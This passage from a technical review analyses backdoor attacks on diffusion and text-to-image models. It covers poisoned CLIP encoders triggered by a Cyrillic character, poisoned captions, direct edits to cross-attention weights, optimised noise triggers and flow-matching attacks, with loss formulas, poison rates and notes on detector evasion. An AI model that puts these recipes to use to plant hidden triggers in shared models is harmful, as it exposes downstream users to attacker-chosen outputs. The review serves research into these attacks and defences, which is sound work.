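If the attack did use an amplified trigger, the limit on detection cannot explain the failures. Alternatively, the NCSN may not have finished learning. The released command sets its learning rate to 0.00002, a tenth of the rate for the CIFAR-10 DDPMs, and the NCSN trained for only about 20% more steps. The TrojDiff experiments showed that a backdoor can appear late in training.

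The sampler may also interfere with the backdoor. In Song and colleagues' sampler for NCSNs, a predictor takes the image from one noise level to the next, and a corrector makes a small Langevin move without changing the level. Hugging Face's default is one corrector move per noise level. The clean model uses the matching pipeline, so the experiment probably included corrector moves.

VillanDiffusion's loss accounts only for the predictor. When the trigger grows in proportion to the noise, the loss trains the network to output ε + ½r, which makes the predictor remove the trigger at the right rate. But the corrector needs the score of the poisoned data, which is −ε/β̂(t) for a given target and trigger, so the network should output ε with no trigger term. The extra ½r makes the corrector remove some of the trigger when all of it should remain.

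By a rough calculation, the effect could be large. At the default settings, each corrector move adds about 0.045β̂(t)² times the score to the image, so the extra ½r removes about 2.25% of the trigger per move. The predictor partly makes up for this loss, because the network then has less trigger to remove. If the network treats any missing trigger as a change in the noise, and the run has 1,000 noise levels between 0.01 and 50, the trigger settles at about 58% of its strength in training.

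The network would then receive images about midway between its clean and poisoned training examples. Some runs might still end in a hat and others in an ordinary picture, which would fit the reported results. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, but an experimenter could do so without new training by turning off the corrector, generating images from the same backdoored weights, and comparing the MSE with the original result. An MSE close to zero would mean that the original experiment underestimated how well the backdoor had been implanted. If the MSE stayed near 0.1, the learning rate would be the next thing to change.

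## Text triggers in Stable Diffusion

A trigger in the starting noise has to be detectable under that noise, and someone has to get it into the victim's sampler. A text-to-image model also takes a prompt, which contains no noise and which anyone can edit. Stable Diffusion has more parts than an unconditional LDM, and an attacker can tamper with each one separately.

The prompt first goes to the text encoder, a network called CLIP that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of vectors, c. The denoising network then reads these vectors through its cross-attention layers, each of which computes

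softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with K = W_K c and V = W_V c

Q comes from the noisy image code, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The softmax scores how well each image position matches each token, and the layer adds a mixture of V, weighted by those scores, to that position. The prompt therefore affects the image only through the weight matrices W_K and W_V.

An attacker can change the text encoder, retrain the denoising network, edit only W_K and W_V, or teach the model a new word from a few images. This choice determines what the backdoor can make the model generate.

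### Tampering with the text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, left the image generator alone and changed only the encoder. They started from two identical copies of CLIP, kept one fixed as a teacher and trained the other. For an ordinary prompt w, the trained copy Ẽ has to give the same vectors as the original E. For a prompt v with the trigger t added, it has to give the vectors that E produces for a text y_t of the attacker's choice. The loss is

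average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) + 0.1 × average of d(E(y_t), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

where d is the negative cosine similarity, which falls as two vectors become more alike.

The main trigger in "Rickrolling the Artist" is a Cyrillic o, which looks the same as a Latin o but has a different character code. In one version of the attack, the trigger makes the model respond as if the user's whole prompt had been replaced by a fixed sentence. In the other, the model responds as if one word of the prompt had been swapped for an attribute such as a style, so most of the picture should stay as requested.

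The attack needs a collection of English texts but no images. Implanting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card, and Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 in the same encoder. The fixed-sentence backdoors became somewhat weaker as their number grew, but they still worked. The poisoned encoder also works outside Stable Diffusion. In an image search system, changing one character of the query made the system return pictures close to the attacker's hidden description.

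An attacker could offer a tool for improving prompts that also inserts the trigger character. The user would see nothing unusual in the text.

Because this backdoor leaves the generator unchanged, it can only trigger images that Stable Diffusion could already generate from a description, not a particular photograph that the model has never learned. Struppek and colleagues also found that parts of the original prompt sometimes still appeared in the images and that some attributes had little effect on celebrities' faces. Reloading the original CLIP encoder removes the backdoor completely.

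### Training the denoising network on triggered captions

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, argued that attacking the text encoder can alter the image only to a limited extent. Their attack, BadT2I, leaves the text encoder unchanged and trains the denoising network instead. One version pastes a patch into the image, a second replaces one object with another, and a third adds a style.

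The attacker pastes the patch onto training images and adds the trigger to their captions. The network then learns to remove noise from these images in the usual way. To protect normal generation, a second loss term compares the network's output on ordinary captions with that of a frozen clean copy.

Replacing a dog with a cat works differently. The attacker takes pictures of cats, changes "cat" to "dog" in the captions and adds the trigger. For a noisy code z_t of a cat picture, the loss is

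‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_dog+trigger) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_cat)‖²

where ε̂ is the frozen clean network. The backdoored network thus learns to respond to "dog" plus the trigger as the clean one responds to "cat". It copies behaviour that the clean model already has, so it needs little data. Zhai and colleagues used at most 500 examples of the two animals, and their shortest attack took 2,000 training steps.

VillanDiffusion's caption attack also trains the denoising network with a frozen encoder, but its target is one complete image. If c is the encoding of a normal caption and c′ the encoding of the same caption with the trigger appended, the loss is

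s_c ‖ε − ε_θ(α̂(t)x + β̂(t)ε, t, c)‖² + s_p ‖ε − ε_θ(α̂(t)y + β̂(t)ε, t, c′)‖²

where x and y now stand for the codes of the training image and the target.

### What the missing correction term implies

The second term contains neither the trigger image r nor the sampler parameter ζ because a caption trigger leaves the starting noise centred on zero, as does the hidden pattern in Li and colleagues' editing attack. Both r and ζ appear in Chou and colleagues' loss for image triggers in a text-to-image model.

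This has a useful consequence for the attacker. If c′ always leads to the same target, the ideal network output is

ε_θ(x_t, t, c′) = [x_t − α̂(t)y]/β̂(t)

which is the correctly rescaled score of the noisy target. The SDE and ODE equations agree whenever the network returns the true score, so the same weights should work with both kinds of sampler, unlike weights trained for an image trigger.

The number of sampling steps should also matter less. A sampler estimates the clean code as [x_t − β̂(t)ε_θ]/α̂(t), and substituting the ideal output gives exactly y at every step, so long and short steps both move toward y. A trained network only approximates this output, however, and Chou and colleagues did not compare samplers in their caption experiment, so that experiment does not test the prediction.

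The noise schedule also matters much less when the trigger is text. Image triggers are limited in an NCSN because very large noise hides them, but noise in the image can't hide a word in the prompt. An attacker still has to train at the model's noise levels, but doesn't have to design a ρ̂(t) for them.

### VillanDiffusion's caption experiment

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1-4 for 50,000 steps with a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At the rank they used, 4, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers for a 1,280 by 768 matrix instead of 983,040. Every training example contributed to both the clean and the backdoor loss.

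They ran the attack on two sets of captioned images, the portraits in CelebA-HQ-Dialog and the 833 cartoon creatures in Pokemon Caption. They held out a tenth of each set for testing and tried ten triggers with two target images, Cat and Hacker. The table gives the hit rates for seven of the triggers, based on their MSE threshold, first for triggered prompts and then for ordinary ones.

| Trigger | CelebA, Hacker | CelebA, Cat | Pokemon, Hacker | Pokemon, Cat |
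|---|---|---|---|---|
| mignneko | 100% / 1% | 100% / 7% | 100% / 16% | 100% / 13% |
| latte coffee | 100% / 2% | 64% / 4% | 100% / 4% | 99% / 11% |
| fedora | 100% / 1% | 100% / 7% | 100% / 12% | 96% / 14% |
| spying | 100% / 1% | 100% / 7% | 100% / 18% | 65% / 28% |
| cat | 100% / 1% | 53% / 5% | 90% / 65% | 70% / 13% |
| sks | 100% / 0% | 100% / 5% | 89% / 76% | 28% / 16% |
| anonymous | 81% / 2% | 4% / 6% | 88% / 78% | 23% / 18% |

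The attack on portraits with the Hacker target clearly succeeded. With "mignneko" as the trigger, the MSE was 0.0044 for triggered prompts and 0.152 for ordinary ones. The FID was 19.8, compared with 24.5 for the clean model, so a user who checked image quality would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

On the Pokemon captions, the model with the trigger "anonymous" produced the Hacker image for 88% of triggered prompts but also for 78% of ordinary ones, so the attack was weaker than the first figure suggests. FID rose from 50 to 184 because most of the outputs for ordinary prompts were that same image. Across the triggers, FID largely rose with the share of ordinary prompts that produced the target image. It was 57 for "latte coffee", where the share was 4%, and 155 for "cat", where it was 65%.

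Low hit rates are harder to interpret because even the clean model, which was not trained on either target, has a hit rate of 24 to 29% on the Pokemon captions and about 72% on the portraits. Its results are identical for Cat and Hacker, which should not happen if Chou and colleagues compared the outputs with two different images, so they probably measured this baseline in some other way. It is safer to compare triggered and ordinary prompts in the same poisoned model. By that standard, "anonymous" with the Cat target failed on both datasets.

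The successful text-trigger runs used 50,000 backdoor examples, whereas the image-trigger attack on an LDM showed no sign of the target after an estimated 18 million at a 30% poison rate. The comparison is loose because the models and training methods differ, but it suggests that the difficulty with image triggers probably lies in recognising the trigger or removing it, rather than in learning to generate the target's latent code.

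### Similar captions and failed triggers

Chou and colleagues explain the failures using caption similarity, the cosine similarity between a caption's encodings with and without the trigger. The denoising network receives only the vectors from the frozen encoder, not the words. If the trigger barely changes these vectors, the network gets almost the same input for two different outputs, an ordinary picture and the target. It then tends to produce the target equally often with and without the trigger.

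The similarity depends on both the captions and the trigger. Chou and colleagues report that "anonymous" changes the encoding considerably in CelebA-HQ-Dialog but only slightly in Pokemon Caption, whereas "mignneko" has low similarity in both. This fits the results for the Hacker target. Struppek and colleagues could use a single character as a trigger because they trained the encoder and could move the triggered prompt's vectors wherever they wanted.

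But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because it does not depend on the target. On the portraits, "anonymous" worked in 81% of cases when the target was Hacker and 4% when it was Cat. The network could evidently distinguish the captions with Hacker as the target, so the failure with Cat must have another cause.

Chance in training may partly explain these results. Chou and colleagues averaged these experiments over three runs, and the 64% for "latte coffee" with Cat is roughly what two successful runs and one failure would produce. When Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the same trigger and dataset and a cat as the target, the MSE was 0.0010, compared with 0.062 in the original experiment. A frozen encoder gives the same encodings in every run, so similarity between encodings would not explain variation between runs.

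The model can in principle learn any difference between two caption encodings, however small, because the encodings contain no randomness. Noise in the starting image, by contrast, can destroy the information that a trigger is present. A higher LoRA rank or longer training might therefore make some of the failed text triggers work, but Chou and colleagues did not vary either.

Another puzzle is that indistinguishable captions should give the target about half the time, since every example carries both losses with equal weight. On the Pokemon captions, "anonymous" gave it about four times in five with Hacker and one time in five with Cat. Guidance, the sampler's exaggeration of the text's effect, might account for this. With ∅ for an empty prompt, Stable Diffusion uses the output

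ε_θ(∅) + s[ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅)]

where s is the scale of the exaggeration. Suppose the target makes up half of the distribution for a given caption and 60% of that for an empty prompt. By a rough calculation that ignores all other effects of the caption, a scale of 7.5, a common default, would reduce the target's share to about 7%. If its share for the empty prompt were 40%, guidance would raise the result to about 93%. Small accidents of training could thus become large differences in hit rate. Generating images from the same weights with s = 1 would test this.

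### Editing the cross-attention weights

Training is not always necessary. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, calculate new values for the cross-attention weights directly. As *REDEditing* (2025), a later attack of the same type, describes the method, the attacker looks for a matrix W′ that treats the trigger text as the original W treats the target text, while staying close to W. If c_i is the trigger's vector and c_t the target's, W′ minimises

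‖W′c_i − Wc_t‖² + ‖W′ − W‖²

For a single pair of vectors, the solution is

W′ = W + W(c_t − c_i)c_iᵀ/(‖c_i‖² + 1)

The attacker does this for W_K and W_V in each cross-attention layer. Multiplying W′ by the vector c of any other token shows the side effects:

W′c = Wc + W(c_t − c_i)(c_i·c)/(‖c_i‖² + 1)

The edit changes a token's effect in proportion to c_i·c, the overlap between its vector and the trigger's. Tokens with vectors orthogonal to the trigger's are unaffected, while similar ones move part of the way towards the target. A trigger that resembles ordinary prompts is therefore harder to implant without affecting those prompts. Such triggers are also harder to implant in VillanDiffusion, but for a different reason.

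Wang and colleagues report a success rate of up to 100% from an edit that takes less than a second and changes 2.2% of the model's parameters. The basic method redirects one piece of text to another and needs no training images. A variant accepts specific images as targets.

### Teaching the model a new word

Many people personalise Stable Diffusion by teaching it a face, a pet or a style from a handful of pictures. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can use the same process to link a trigger to pictures of the wrong thing. They found that triggers new to the vocabulary worked much better than those made of existing words.

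Textual Inversion, a common personalisation method, freezes the whole model and learns only the input vector of a new token. DreamBooth, another common method, fine-tunes the denoising network so that a phrase in the prompt comes to mean the new subject. Textual Inversion hardly affects normal use, because the model processes prompts without the new token as it did before. However, the victim must install the attacker's token, and nobody will type it without being told to.

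### The attacks under one protocol

The original papers use different tasks and measures, so their success rates are not comparable. Lin and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5 using the same task, drawing a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the cat appeared and how many of the prompt's other details the image included.

| Attack | Part changed | Poisoned examples | Time | Success | Other details kept | FID |
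|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, fixed sentence | Text encoder | 25,600 | 5 minutes | 97% | 6% | 19.3 |
| Textual Inversion | Vector of a new token | 6 | 39 minutes | 89% | 30% | 18.4 |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | 0 | 17 seconds | 61% | 85% | 17.7 |
| DreamBooth | Denoising network | 6 | 44 minutes | 51% | 60% | 38.3 |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | 500 | 3.9 hours | 40% | 82% | 18.0 |

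The two attacks with the highest success rates are also the worst at preserving the rest of the picture. Rickrolling changes the rest because the tested version replaces the whole prompt. This may not matter to an attacker who wants to shock the user with an offensive image, but one who wants a subtle change to go unnoticed would do better with EvilEdit, despite its lower success rate.

EvilEdit's 61% is well below the original paper's "up to 100%", which describes the best case. The image classifier's figure of 37% is probably too low, because the classifier recognised the dog in only about half of the normal images. The classifier's figures are therefore better for ranking attacks than for estimating how often they work.

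Results from the two personalisation attacks support Huang and colleagues' preference for new tokens. With Textual Inversion, normal images were almost identical to the clean model's (LPIPS distance 0.006). With DreamBooth, the distance was 0.59, and FID was about twice as high as for the other attacks.

BadT2I comes last in this test but does very well on other tasks. It pasted a patch into the image in 99.6% of cases and turned pictures black and white in 91%, preserving about 90% of the other details in both tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that targets are easier to produce when they do not contradict the prompt. This fits the mechanism, because "dog" is still in the prompt and pulls the output towards a dog, while nothing in an ordinary prompt conflicts with a patch in the corner. Rickrolling's attribute version succeeded slightly more often on the black-and-white task, at 96%, but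 kept only 66% of the other details.

Lin and colleagues tested VillanDiffusion's caption attack separately because its target is a fixed image. The attack took about 29 hours, by far the longest of the text-trigger attacks. It reproduced its target more exactly than any of the four image-trigger attacks did on a CIFAR-10 DDPM, but the models and datasets are too different for a ranking.

### Later attacks and newer models

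Later attacks mostly make text triggers more natural or reduce the resources needed to implant them. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, criticise earlier methods for relying on unnatural prompts that people find hard to read. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the meaning of a prompt as the trigger instead of a particular character or word. It trains the cross-attention layers to imitate another model's output when that meaning is present. *STEDiff* reports that backdoor fine-tuning is redundant in space and time, which suggests that attackers could implant the same backdoors with less memory and computation.

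The success measurements discussed here come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022. Struppek and colleagues expected other encoders and generators to be similarly vulnerable but acknowledged that this had not yet been shown. Newer models differ in ways that could affect the results. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, has three text encoders and replaces the U-Net with a transformer that updates the text vectors as they pass through its layers.

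An attacker who poisoned one of Stable Diffusion 3's three text encoders would control only part of the text signal. EvilEdit's formula would apply directly only to the first layer, because later layers no longer receive the encoder's original vectors. Training on triggered captions should carry over most easily, since it requires only a training loss and a target. Stable Diffusion 3 learns to predict ε − x_0 instead of ε, so the attacker would train it to output ε − y for triggered captions, again without a correction term. These predictions are based on the models' design, and results from older Stable Diffusion versions can't confirm them.

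## Trigger design and the amount of poisoned data

In Chou and colleagues' experiments, image triggers needed a poison rate of 70 to 90% on an LDM and worked only part of the time on an NCSN. Both results came from hand-made patches (a stop sign and a pair of eyeglasses), so the patches may have been the problem rather than the models. Later attacks keep VillanDiffusion's loss, or one very close to it, but compute the trigger by optimisation. These triggers sharply reduced the poison rate needed on DDPMs, and one worked on an LDM at 5%, but NCSNs still needed far more poisoned data.

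### Computing a trigger

A computed trigger is a faint pattern δ that can cover the whole image. The attacker caps the largest value of δ to keep it hard to see, then adds δ to the starting noise ε, so sampling begins from ε + δ.

Li and colleagues optimise the trigger and the model together. In each round, the training program first holds the network fixed and adjusts δ to reduce

‖S(ε_θ, ε + δ) − y‖², with no value of δ larger than C

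where S is a complete sampling run and y is the target. It then holds δ fixed and trains the network on clean and poisoned examples. The trigger thus moves towards patterns that the current network most easily turns into the target, while the network gets better at producing it. This takes a lot of computing time because each adjustment of δ needs gradients through every sampling step. Training from scratch on one graphics card took about three days for CIFAR-10 and twelve for CelebA-HQ.

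Han computes the pattern for UIBDiffusion without using the diffusion model. The method builds on universal adversarial perturbations, small patterns that each change an image classifier's predicted class on most images. The original algorithm for finding them goes through the images one at a time. For each image x, it finds the smallest change d for which C(x + v + d) ≠ C(x), where C(x) is the predicted class and v is the pattern so far. It then adds d to v and shrinks the result if it exceeds a size limit.

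Han instead trains a generator network to produce an additive pattern τ and a spatial distortion f. The training maximises the cross-entropy H(C(x ⊗ f + τ), C(x)), which measures the difference between the outputs of a classifier C on the altered and original images. Only τ becomes the trigger. In backdoor training, the triggered image is r = x + κτ, where κ sets the strength, so the pattern covers the whole image instead of replacing part of it. The choice of τ does not depend on the backdoor target.

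Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, compute the trigger before changing any of the model's weights. They start the clean model from ε + δ, run it down to a random step t, and compare the result, M(ε + δ, t), with the target at the same noise level. The objective is the average of

‖α̂(t)y + β̂(t)ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖²

The attacker therefore searches for a pattern δ that already brings the clean model's output close to the target. No value of δ may exceed 0.15, and at most a fifth of the values may be nonzero. For a CIFAR-10 model, the search took about five minutes, compared with two hours for the 50 epochs of backdoor training that followed. The attacker needs a clean copy of the victim model or another diffusion model as a substitute.

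### Why a computed pattern may be easier to learn

Truong and Le attribute the advantage to the smaller change that training has to make to the weights. When a stop sign is added to the starting noise, a clean model produces a faulty image far from the target, so the weights have to change considerably. If the trigger already steers the output towards the target, they have to change less, and the attack needs fewer poisoned examples. Li and colleagues' joint optimisation should have the same benefit.

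Han's pattern has no such advantage because its objective doesn't include the target. Han argues that it works because it shifts the distribution of the noise about as much as a visible trigger does. The pattern may also work because image networks tend to be sensitive to similar patterns, so one that disrupts a classifier could also be easy for a denoising network to detect. But misleading a classifier is not enough by itself. In Han's comparison, an ordinary universal perturbation produced the target in 44% of triggered runs, while the new pattern did so in 100%.

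In principle, computed triggers are no easier for a network to detect under noise than a stop sign. On CIFAR-10, a stop sign can have a norm of up to 24, while a pattern capped at 0.2 everywhere, Li and colleagues' usual limit, has a norm of at most 11, and a TooBad trigger has at most 3.7. If a network still learns the fainter patterns from fewer poisoned examples, then detecting the stop sign under the noise was not the main difficulty on a DDPM.

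Part of the benefit may come from the match between training and activation rather than from optimisation. Li and colleagues train with δ alone, so the two match exactly, whereas poisoned examples with a stop sign also contain a photograph. Training with a random pattern of the same size would show how much this matters. An experimenter could test the head-start explanation by computing a trigger for the hat and then training it with the cat as the target. If the explanation is right, the attack should need more poisoned data.

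### Results by model family

The table compares the main results with the success rates reported for VillanDiffusion in the same papers. A dash means the paper does not state the value as a number. The FID of an unpoisoned model is in brackets.

| Model and data | Attack and sampler | Poison rate | Success | MSE | FID | VillanDiffusion's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues, DDIM | 5% | – | 0.0031 | 11.8 (12.8) | – |
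| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Han, SDE | 5% | 100% | 0.0017–0.0023 | 19.0–19.6 (20.3) | 56% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Truong and Le, SDE | 0.2% | 68% | 0.033 | – | 0% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Truong and Le, SDE | 1% | 93% | 0.010 | – | 0% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Truong and Le, SDE | 5% | 98% | 0.0038 | – | 38% |
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | Truong and Le, SDE | 10% | 99% | 0.0023 | – | 96% |
| DDPM, CelebA-HQ | Li and colleagues, DDIM | 30% | – | 0.0046 | 11.2 (12.4) | – |
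| DDPM, CelebA-HQ | Han, SDE | 20% | 100% | – | – | – |
| LDM, CelebA-HQ | Truong and Le, SDE | 5% | 98% | 0.003 | – | 32% |
| LDM, CelebA-HQ | Truong and Le, SDE | 10% | 99% | 0.002 | – | 76% |
| NCSN, CIFAR-10 | Han | 50% | 12% | 0.101 | 41.8 (24.2) | – |
| NCSN, CIFAR-10 | Han | 98% | 82% | 0.038 | 73.3 (24.2) | – |
| NCSN, CIFAR-10 | Truong and Le, SDE | 30% | 84% | 0.041 | – | 0% |
| NCSN, CIFAR-10 | Truong and Le, SDE | 50% | 98% | 0.010 | – | 70% |

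### Fewer poisoned examples on DDPMs

Li and colleagues' computed trigger can be compared fairly closely with Chou and colleagues' patch. Both groups fine-tuned a pre-trained model for 100 epochs at a 10% poison rate, using almost the same loss. Chou and colleagues' MSE for the stop sign trigger and hat target was 0.0123 with UniPC. Li and colleagues' MSE was 0.00003 after 30 epochs and 0.000006 after 100. The samplers differ, but both are ODE samplers, so the trigger probably accounts for much of the gap.

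A stronger trigger did not always help. In Li and colleagues' experiments with the hat as the target, the MSE fell from 0.0023 to 0.00008 when they raised the cap on trigger strength from 0.1 to 0.2, then rose to 0.0011 at 0.3. Random variation between training runs may be as large as the effect of the cap.

Li and colleagues also tested a trigger drawn afresh each time from a Gaussian centred on δ with variance 1 and added to the usual noise. The MSE was only 0.00002 at an FID of 12.9, but this variant gives the network a much more obvious cue because the combined noise has variance 2 instead of 1, an unmistakable difference across 3,072 values per image. The network may therefore have achieved the low error with little use of the pattern.

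TooBad reduced the amount of poisoned data the most. At a 0.2% poison rate, only 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are poisoned, so the model sees about 5,000 backdoor examples over 50 epochs. That was enough for a 68% success rate with a hat as the target image, while a stop-sign trigger reached 38% after 125,000 examples in the same tests. At the 0.2% rate, TooBad also succeeded 66% of the time with a cat target and 63% with a stop-sign target. Its advantage almost disappears at a 10% rate, where the stop-sign trigger succeeds 96% of the time and has a higher structural similarity than TooBad, 0.986 against 0.961.

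However, the statistical limit that made small triggers useless in an NCSN's large noise also applies to a trigger as faint as TooBad's. When the trigger has a norm of 3.7 and the noise has variance 1, the target can appear in 99% of triggered runs only if it also appears in at least 8% of ordinary ones. For a 93% success rate, the minimum is about 1%. TooBad's results at low poison rates are therefore compatible with a well-hidden backdoor, but its near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 imply either frequent false activations or a stronger trigger than the stated constraints allow. Counting how often the target, a hat, appears in ordinary outputs would settle this.

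The same limit raises doubts about Han's 100% success rate on CIFAR-10. Han reports a distance of 1.80 between a marked and an unmarked image, which becomes 3.6 on the model's scale if the measurement used pixel values from 0 to 1 and the model uses −1 to 1. Even at 3.6, a success rate that rounds to 100% would require the hat to appear in about 15% of ordinary outputs, which is unlikely because the poisoned model's FID is close to the unpoisoned model's. An unpoisoned DDPM also produced black images when Han added the trigger to its noise, and such a faint pattern should not cause that every time. The starting noise in these tests probably contained a larger shift than the reported distance.

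Truong and Le could not reproduce the advantage of Han's pattern over the stop sign. At a 5% poisoning rate, they measured 16% success for Han's pattern and 38% for the stop sign, whereas Han reported 100% and 56%. Both studies used the hat as the target, an SDE sampler, 50 epochs, and the same learning rate and batch size. Truong and Le's results support the head-start explanation, since a pattern chosen without reference to the target did worse than an arbitrary patch. But the disagreement is too large to treat either set of figures as settled.

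### Samplers

Li and colleagues tested only ODE samplers. With a second-order DPM-Solver, the MSE was 0.0031, the same as with DDIM. The backdoored model's FID was 9.5, compared with 12.8 for the clean model, but they give the same clean-model figure for DDIM, so the better score may come from the sampler. Truong and Le used an SDE sampler with 1,000 steps throughout.

Han tested eleven samplers on a DDPM and reports 100% success with all of them, but apparently trained separate models for SDE and ODE samplers. The finding that one set of weights cannot suit both should still hold, because a computed trigger doesn't change the correction that each kind of sampler requires. With an SDE sampler, the attack reached 100% success within ten epochs at a 30% poison rate, while with DDIM, an ODE sampler, it needed a 70% rate to do so.

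### A much lower threshold on an LDM

Truong and Le's results suggest that the high threshold in Chou and colleagues' LDM experiment was not inherent to latent diffusion. TooBad succeeded in 98% of runs at a 5% poison rate. The latent space has more values than a CIFAR-10 image, so the trigger can have a norm of about 7.4, and the statistical limit therefore allows this result without frequent false activations.

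Truong and Le used the stop sign trigger for the VillanDiffusion baseline, which reached 76% at a 10% poison rate after 50 epochs. Chou and colleagues' stop sign had failed at a 50% poison rate after 2,000 epochs. A computed trigger improves the attack, but an attacker can evidently backdoor an LDM at a moderate poison rate without one.

The difference could come from how the trigger enters the latent noise. Truong and Le treat an LDM as a DDPM in latent space and optimise δ there, so the encoder never distorts the pattern. If they also placed the stop sign directly in the latent space, the trigger was identical in every example. This would support the idea that Chou and colleagues' network had trouble recognising a trigger whose code varied with the face behind it. But Truong and Le used an SDE sampler, while Chou and colleagues used ODE samplers, so the sampler and the matching loss could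 also explain the difference.

The evidence for a low threshold comes from this one comparison. Li and colleagues did not test an LDM. Han lists the public CelebA-HQ LDM among the attacked models but describes the CelebA-HQ experiment as fine-tuning a pixel-space DDPM from Google, so that experiment can't count as a success on an LDM.

### High poison rates on NCSNs

NCSNs remain the hardest of the three families to backdoor. Han started from the clean NCSN that Chou and colleagues had trained, but the success rate was only 34% at a 90% poison rate. It rose to 82% at a 98% poison rate, but FID was 73.3, about three times the unpoisoned model's. These figures do not support Han's claim that a single trigger is effective on all diffusion models, at least if image quality must remain normal.

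Han's measurements also weaken the evidence that Chou and colleagues' own NCSN attack partly succeeded. Han's NCSN, trained without poisoned data, turned triggered noise into ordinary pictures, which had an MSE of 0.106 to the target image of a hat. Chou and colleagues' attack had an MSE of 0.107, which is no better than that of a clean NCSN. The baseline of 0.241 comes from DDPMs, which produce black images in the same test.

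Chou and colleagues' structural similarity of 0.459 is better evidence of a backdoor than their mean squared error (MSE), since Han measured a similarity of only 0.033 without a backdoor. In Han's results, a similarity of 0.459 would correspond to a success rate of roughly 50%, but also to an MSE of about 0.065, which is hard to reconcile with the MSE that Chou and colleagues report.

TooBad did much better on NCSNs than the weak early attacks, with a 69% success rate at a 25% poison rate and 98% at 50%. However, Truong and Le must have scaled the trigger with the noise or used a model with unusually little noise, because at σ_T = 50, a trigger of norm 3.7 could raise the chance of the target by at most three percentage points.

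Some of Truong and Le's error values for NCSNs are also impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They report an MSE of 0.428 for the stop sign at a 70% success rate, but the 30% of outputs that failed can contribute at most 0.30, and the successful ones should add very little. A misplaced decimal point would explain this value and four similar ones. The success rates may still be correct.

Their stop-sign baseline failed completely at poison rates up to 45% and reached a 70% success rate at 50%. Chou and colleagues reported about the same success rate at a nominal poison rate of 10%. The two experiments agree fairly well if the extra trigger-only examples Chou and colleagues used raised the backdoor's share of the training data to about 44%.

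### Limits that better triggers do not remove

A better trigger reduces the poison rate needed on both DDPMs and NCSNs, but the reduction is proportionally larger on DDPMs. To reach a success rate of nearly 70%, TooBad needed a poison rate of 0.2% on a DDPM and 25% on an NCSN, about 125 times as much. The stop-sign trigger needed between 5 and 10% on the DDPM and 50% on the NCSN for the same success rate, five to ten times as much. The model family, or something about how these experiments train it, therefore has a large effect on the required poison rate, separate from that of the trigger.

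All of these attacks require control of the training, which lets the attacker choose the poison rate. A low rate therefore matters less than it may seem, although Truong and Le argue that attackers can usually poison only a small part of the training data. In practice, a low rate shortens training and does less damage to normal images. All three kinds of computed trigger also evaded at least some existing detectors in their designers' tests.

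In a picture that a user submits for editing, a faint pattern is also easier to hide than a stop sign, but this advantage disappears if the trigger has to scale with an NCSN's noise.

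## Other diffusion variants and models trained on their output

A backdoor attack on the starting noise shifts the distribution from which sampling begins and trains the network to follow a path from there to the target. VillanDiffusion derives that path for models that add Gaussian noise to an image. Researchers have since attacked models that sample along straight paths, start from an image, or generate text by filling in blanks, and most of these attacks need simpler formulas than attacks on DDPMs. Other researchers have tested whether backdoors in a diffusion model also harm classifiers that train on its images or rely on it to clean their inputs.

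### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity used to turn noise into data. *Rectified flow*, its most popular form, draws a straight line between each image x_0 and a noise sample ε, as *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) explains. With t running from 0 at the image to 1 at the noise, a point on the line is x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, and the velocity is ε − x_0. The sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0.

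Since x_t is still a multiple of the image plus Gaussian noise, VillanDiffusion's poisoned process applies with α̂(t) = 1 − t and β̂(t) = t. The trigger's weight must rise from 0 to 1, and ρ̂(t) = t does this:

x′_t = (1 − t)y + tr + tε

The rate of change of x′_t is ε + r − y, so the attacker trains the network v_θ with the loss ‖ε + r − y − v_θ(x′_t, t)‖². Unlike the DDPM loss, it has no step-dependent coefficient. BadDiffusion's choice of 1 − α̂(t) and the alternative, β̂(t), are the same function here.

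Rearranging the formula for x′_t shows that this velocity equals (x′_t − y)/t. A perfectly trained network would therefore send every triggered input straight to the target, even in a single step. Flow samplers normally add no fresh noise, but one that did would remove the trigger too early, as an SDE sampler does with a DDPM backdoor trained for ODE samplers. These predictions are derived from the formula rather than measured.

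In *TrojFlow*, Qi and Xu (2024) attack flow models, which they argue are natural targets. They treat a backdoor as a translation from one distribution of images to another. A flow model can connect any two distributions, so the attacker can train and sample with a much simpler set-up than a diffusion model requires.

*FlowHijack* (2026) attacks flow-matching models that generate a robot's movements from an image and an instruction. The attack manipulates the velocity field and reached success rates of up to 100%, while success on normal tasks typically fell by less than 3.5%. One of its triggers is a conspicuous patch of white pixels. This is evidence that backdoors threaten systems that act on camera images, as Chou and colleagues had suggested they might. It does not test the formula above, because a trigger in the image leaves the starting noise unchanged.

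### Diffusion bridges

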